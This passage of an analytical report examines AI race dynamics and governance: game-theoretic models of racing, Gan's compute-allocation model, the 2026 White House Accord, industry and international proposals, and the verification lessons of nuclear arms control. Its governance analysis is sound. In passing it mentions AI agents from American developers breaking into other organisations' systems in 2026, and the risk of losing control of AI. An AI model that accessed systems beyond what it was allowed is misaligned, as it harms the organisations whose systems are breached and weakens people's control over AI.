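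A simplified calculation shows why both matter. It uses Armstrong and colleagues' scale: 1 for a country's own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* for its rival's success, where *e* is enmity. If the laggard holds back, the leader succeeds safely and the laggard gets 1 − *e*. If it rushes out an unsafe system, there is a 20% chance of disaster. Otherwise it overtakes the leader with probability *w*. The gamble is worth taking when

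*w* > 0.25 × (1 − *e*)/*e*

When *e* is 0.2, the laggard never gambles, because even certain victory would not be worth the risk. When *e* is 0.5, it gambles if its chance of overtaking the leader is above 25%. When *e* is 0.8, a chance of just over 6% is enough.

This matters for American chip controls, which are meant to keep China from catching up. Suppose the controls cut China's chance of overtaking the United States from 20% to 12%, but China sees them as an attempt to keep it down and its enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Without the controls, China would need a chance above 25% to gamble, so it holds back. With them, it needs only about 11%, so it gambles. If the controls had no effect on enmity, they would increase safety. Nobody can measure these quantities, and Beijing's tight control of AI suggests that China might be cautious even when behind. But people who assume that a longer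 American lead is always safer are also assuming that China won't become more hostile as it falls further behind.

### Would a faster race be safer?

In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives. In this "pre-AGI zone", governments can't tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend, so they assume the worst. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI may be harder to judge than nuclear weapons, since satellites can count missiles but not improvements in software. Kreps expects full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. She thinks that if development happened faster and rivals could watch it, they would have less time to misjudge each other.

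She also thinks AGI could help keep the peace. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis and see, for example, how a blockade might lead to fighting that neither side wanted. If rivals ran similar simulations, they might at least agree on what would happen next. She accepts that the systems could make mistakes and that leaders might trust them too much.

Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, argues in the same collection that the speed itself is the danger. Companies already skimp on safety and security to stay ahead, he says, and governments will do the same as they come to depend on AI. He describes four kinds of crisis that fierce competition makes more likely. Two countries' automated weapons could escalate a conflict before people understood it, much as trading programs caused the stock market's "flash crash" in 2010. A government could attack because it thought a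 rival was about to gain an unbeatable weapon. Terrorists could use AI to make a biological weapon or launch a cyberattack. Finally, people could lose control of an AI system.

They disagree partly because their forecasts differ. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the ambiguous period is nearly over and there is little left to gain by shortening it. His date now looks too early, given that none of the six models Hong tested in late 2026 met the standard for an employee. But Kreps's forecast of 15 to 30 years may be too long, because AI has advanced quickly since she made it.

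Kreps is right that a shorter period of danger is better if nothing else changes. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that uncertainty about AI leads to a war. The total risk would be about 18% over 20 years and about 5% over five. But if hurrying raised the annual chance to 4%, the risk over five years would also be about 18%. There would also be only a quarter as much time for safety research, which Kreps largely leaves aside.

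The events of 2026 fit Brundage's account better. None of the American developers whose agents broke into other organisations' systems was trying to start an international crisis. But if such an agent broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have to work out quickly whether the breach was an accident or an attack. Kreps is right that this uncertainty is dangerous, but developers made it worse by releasing more capable agents in quick succession.

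Her proposal also depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress, through evidence such as published test results or estimates of the computing power each is using. She admits that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by being open while its rival is secretive. Racing increases the temptation to hide. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds that verification also becomes less effective as rivals come to believe AGI is close, because less time remains to punish cheating. Governments would therefore need to set up ways to monitor each other before development sped up, and a faster race would give them less time to do so.

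Brundage also wants more openness, which slowing down would not automatically produce. If two governments developed AI slowly and in secret, they would have more time for safety research, but each would also spend more years guessing what the other was about to do.

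## Would common rules slow the race?

A common rule limits every competitor at once, so no company falls behind by obeying it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much such a rule could slow development and how much danger it could prevent.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies compete to get through this period. Each devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research, chooses what share to use for making its models more capable, and serves customers with the rest.

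### From computing power to catastrophe

Computing power doubles every six months in the model, whatever the companies decide. A company that puts four times as much of it into capability research only doubles its pace. But better models also help with the research, so by the end the same computing power produces ten times as much progress as at the start. A company that spends a share *x* on capability research finishes after *T* months, where

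*T* = 12 × log₂[1 + 1.83√(0.5/*x*)]

At a share of 50%, this takes 18 months. Halving the share to 25% adds only about four months, because a slower company reaches each stage with more computing power.

The hazard at any moment is

[*h* + *k* × speed of progress] × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of using a model of the current capability, *k* is the danger of training a more capable one, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual 5% cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard over the whole period, so an *H* of 1.39 means a 75% probability.

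Slowing down gives safety research more time before each stage, but it also means using dangerous models for longer. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the companies down.

### Why the companies go so fast

In the model, a catastrophe caused by one company wipes out all three. Finishing a month sooner is worth 0.25% to a company because it prefers early profits to late ones, and another 2.5% because it improves the company's chance of winning a commercial prize that makes up half the industry's value. So the company is willing to add 0.0275 to *H* for each month it saves. It ignores the losses of its two rivals, who face the same added hazard. If it counted them, the loss would triple to about 0.083.

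A common rule changes all three companies' speed together. One of them still wins the prize, so finishing a month sooner is worth only 0.25% to the industry. The rule that maximises their joint profits therefore slows research until another month of delay would reduce *H* by 0.0025, a standard 33 times as strict.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
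|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that can add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

If every company also had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the probability would be 4.1% under a common rule but still 53.6% in a race. The racing companies would respond to the extra safety by raising their spending on capability research from 50% to 75%.

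The risk also rises with the number of racing companies, from 53% with two to 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that more companies make a race more dangerous, but their companies divide a fixed pool of resources, while each of Gan's companies has its own computing power.

Using 0.06% of computing power for capability research comes close to halting it at first. But computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by the end that share is more than three times the computing power a racing company uses for capability research at the start. This assumes companies would keep adding chips at the same rate for almost six years while using nearly all of them to serve customers.

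### Assumptions behind the numbers

The 75% and the 18 months are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend the assumed 50% on capability research. The model can therefore show how much a rule might achieve if real companies race this hard and a catastrophe is likely, but it can't show whether either is true.

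Gan also runs the model with a 25% risk of catastrophe at full speed. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8% and, by the formula above, lengthens the takeoff period to about 48 months. Racing companies' standard is about seven times as lax as the rule's, instead of 33 times.

In some settings, the model can't reproduce the assumed speed. If the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, companies would spend more than 50% on capability research even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks below that limit, at 5% to 10%. Gan replies that those figures include the possibility of no rapid takeoff, so the risk during one should be higher.

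The fit also fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. Each month with a dangerous system is then so risky that hurrying through can seem safer. A failed fit is not evidence that the race would disappear, because companies in a 12-month takeoff still race as hard as they can, at 95%, when the contest is kept at its original strength.

The paper is a single-author preprint. The author used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, and says all of Claude's output was then checked. In the paper's model, companies choose a speed and keep it, whereas those in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down when a rival does. The paper may therefore underestimate what companies could achieve without a binding rule.

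### One careful company, or no secrets

If one company slows to the common rule's pace by itself, its two rivals cut their spending on capability research only from 50% to 35%, because they are still competing with each other. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction when the same limit binds all three. A promise by all three to keep to that pace wouldn't hold, because each would gain by breaking it.

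Gan finds one other way to slow the companies to the common rule's pace, which is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each company's research would also advance all three together, and each would weigh the whole added hazard against a benefit it shared with the others.

Real companies that publish their AI models usually do so late and keep some research private, which restores part of the advantage. Foreign rivals could also use the findings. The model treats danger as AI systems pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend, so it leaves out criminals who might use what the companies publish. It gives a reason to think that openness weakens the incentive to race, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular AI system should be public.

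### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, assign an internal team to check those controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

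According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" but that it creates no new legal requirements. It sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits.

Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because it puts no limit on speed. It could still reduce the danger by improving safety work, but the companies in the model respond to any improvement by speeding up, which cancels part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but only to 66% after the companies sped up.

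Gan may be too pessimistic, because the model doesn't account for an auditor finding something alarming. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests went badly, and an outside auditor's report to the board could have the same effect.

More than two months after the signing, the companies were still setting dates for the basic steps. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they met officials on 3 December and agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that a new federal Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on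 4 October, so by the start of February.

### What the companies have asked for

Several company leaders want more than the Accord. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body, funded by the companies and backed by Washington, that would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that the tests would be voluntary at first and could later be required for selling a model in the United States. The body would control what companies release but not how fast they train.

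Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. A company can take the first step alone, as Anthropic did. Only the other two involve a common limit on speed.

He had become more specific by December. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. Amodei's version includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. David Sacks, the White House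 adviser, called the plan regulatory capture.

Amodei's proposal is the closest to Gan's common rule, but it is much milder. If companies went through four generations of models during the takeoff period, four pauses would add at most eight to twelve months. In the main scenario of Gan's model, even the best common rule with a 12-month limit leaves a 47% risk. The comparison is rough, because Gan's rule slows all research evenly, while Amodei's pauses would interrupt only some of it.

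### The Call for Control

On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also urge UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the call, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

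Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 leaders who endorsed the statement, including those of Germany, Canada and the European Commission. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them at launch. The statement has no legal force and doesn't specify the thresholds. The governments that signed can influence the leading companies through their own markets, but they can't tell an American company how to train a model in America.

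### Washington and Beijing start talking

Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents. Washington said the next exchange would be "by November 2026" and Beijing said "in November 2026", according to the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House did not say when the channel would start. It also did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would share, as the Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out.

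The channel's usefulness will depend on those details. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into systems in either country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. California already requires the largest developers to report such incidents, but to the state rather than the federal government.

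On 10 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks at the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month.

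Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments confirmed that agreement in writing.

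The United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent described American companies' lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December. Their agreements up to that point did not limit how fast either country could develop AI.

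The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What it limits or requires | Who checks | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Volunteers at first, later anyone selling a frontier model in the US | Safety tests before release | The standards body | Later, no access to the American market |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Safety effort | Each company's auditor and board committee | None |
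| Amodei's December plan | Frontier developers, if it becomes law | Speed and safety effort | Auditors and evaluators inside companies | The government might block training or a release |
| Call for Control | Nobody | Safety effort and disclosure | Perhaps a UN institution | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments, by political promise | Disclosure of incidents | Nobody | None |

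### Could anyone check a limit on speed?

Gan's common rule would be extremely hard to enforce. Companies train models and serve customers with the same chips, so an inspector would have to know what each chip was doing. Suppose a company obeyed the 0.06% limit in public but secretly used another 1% of its computing power for capability research. By Gan's formulas, it would finish about two years before its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would rise from a third to about 75%.

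Governments could more easily count chips or look for large training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, relies on one analysis that suggests outsiders could detect a hidden facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At typical efficiency, such a facility could exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. A secret project just below the detection limit could therefore train a substantial model, though probably not one that led the world by late 2026.

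The overview doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or how they should respond to a violation. The two countries may also refuse effective inspections. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model may also learn how to build one.

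Evaluators inside companies avoid some of this problem, since they work under confidentiality rules and answer to the same legal system as the company. They are a promising way to enforce a domestic limit, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's evaluators into its leading laboratories.

### When competitors agree to slow down

Competition law is another obstacle because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to compete less. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Cases like this give officials reason to distrust companies that want to slow a technology together, even for safety.

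American antitrust law leaves some room for cooperation. Gan points to Justice Department guidance that applies a "rule of reason" assessment to qualifying research ventures and work on standards, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. A shared safety test would probably be easier to defend than an agreement on how much research each company may do. Gan notes that even the Accord's regular meetings on standards, which don't deal with speed, may raise antitrust concerns.

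The simplest solution is for a government to set the limit. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, and American courts generally let competitors lobby together for a law. Antitrust law is therefore a serious problem for the coordination between companies that Amodei proposed in September, but a much smaller one for the powers he wanted the government to have in December.

### Countries and developers outside the agreement

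A rule for American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones. Hassabis wants his tests to apply to every frontier model, wherever it was developed and whether or not its weights are public, but TechCentral notes that he doesn't explain how an American body would compel Chinese developers to take part. The United States could stop them from selling their models in the country, but it would struggle to stop people from downloading the weights. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, rejects the premise and argues that security comes from broad access.

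Supporters of a rule can reply that followers depend on leaders. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a foreign follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

A year's grace is useful, but the common rule in Gan's other paper takes 51 months longer than racing. If American companies followed it and China didn't, they would lose their lead before long. Gan also finds that milder domestic rules can lower the risk from the leader while raising the risk for the world, because they slow the leader near the end, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. One such rule, a delay before new models can be used for research, resembles the pause Amodei wants.

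### What happens to the chips during a pause

The United States and China could agree to pause, but Gan argues that the agreement would become harder to sustain over time. Computing power would keep growing, so the longer the pause lasted, the faster either country could progress by cheating. After two years there would be 16 times as much computing power, and the follower would need less than six months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader, down from 12 at the start.

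Each country therefore has to monitor the other more closely as the pause goes on. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. The pause could last almost 32 months if monitoring were half as expensive, but the countries would never agree to pause if it were twice as expensive. These figures depend on assumed costs and benefits, so they illustrate the problem but don't predict when a real agreement would fail.

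These results are still a warning for longer plans. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" has the two countries pause from 2035 to 2040, about twice as long as even the cheap monitoring supports. Verified safety research by both countries would extend the original 19 months to about 25.

Governments could also limit the growth of computing power. If neither country added chips, the follower's 12 months wouldn't shrink in the model. But a limit on chips would also restrict harmless research and services for customers, so it would cost both economies more than a limit on training alone.

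### The Baruch Plan and what came after

Governments have tried before to control a dangerous new technology completely. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, starting with the mining of uranium. It would inspect every country, and no government could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its atomic bombs only once the system was working.

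The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Each country had asked the other to take the first risk. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet alternative would have required the United States to disarm before it could inspect anything. An AI freeze that left America ahead would require China to take a similar risk.

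Later agreements were less ambitious and easier to check. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which could be mistaken for earthquakes, because they couldn't agree on inspections. In 1972 the two superpowers limited the number of missile launchers, which their satellites could count. By 1987 they trusted inspections enough to agree to eliminate a whole class of missiles, and inspectors watched them destroy more than 2,600.

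Without such checks, a treaty could fail completely. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous bioweapons programme for years after joining.

Large data centres, like missile launchers, are easier to detect than germs in a laboratory, so a limit on computing power has better prospects than a limit on research. But the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on launchers didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and both countries added thousands. If the United States and China limited only their data centres, they might compete to get more capability out of every chip.
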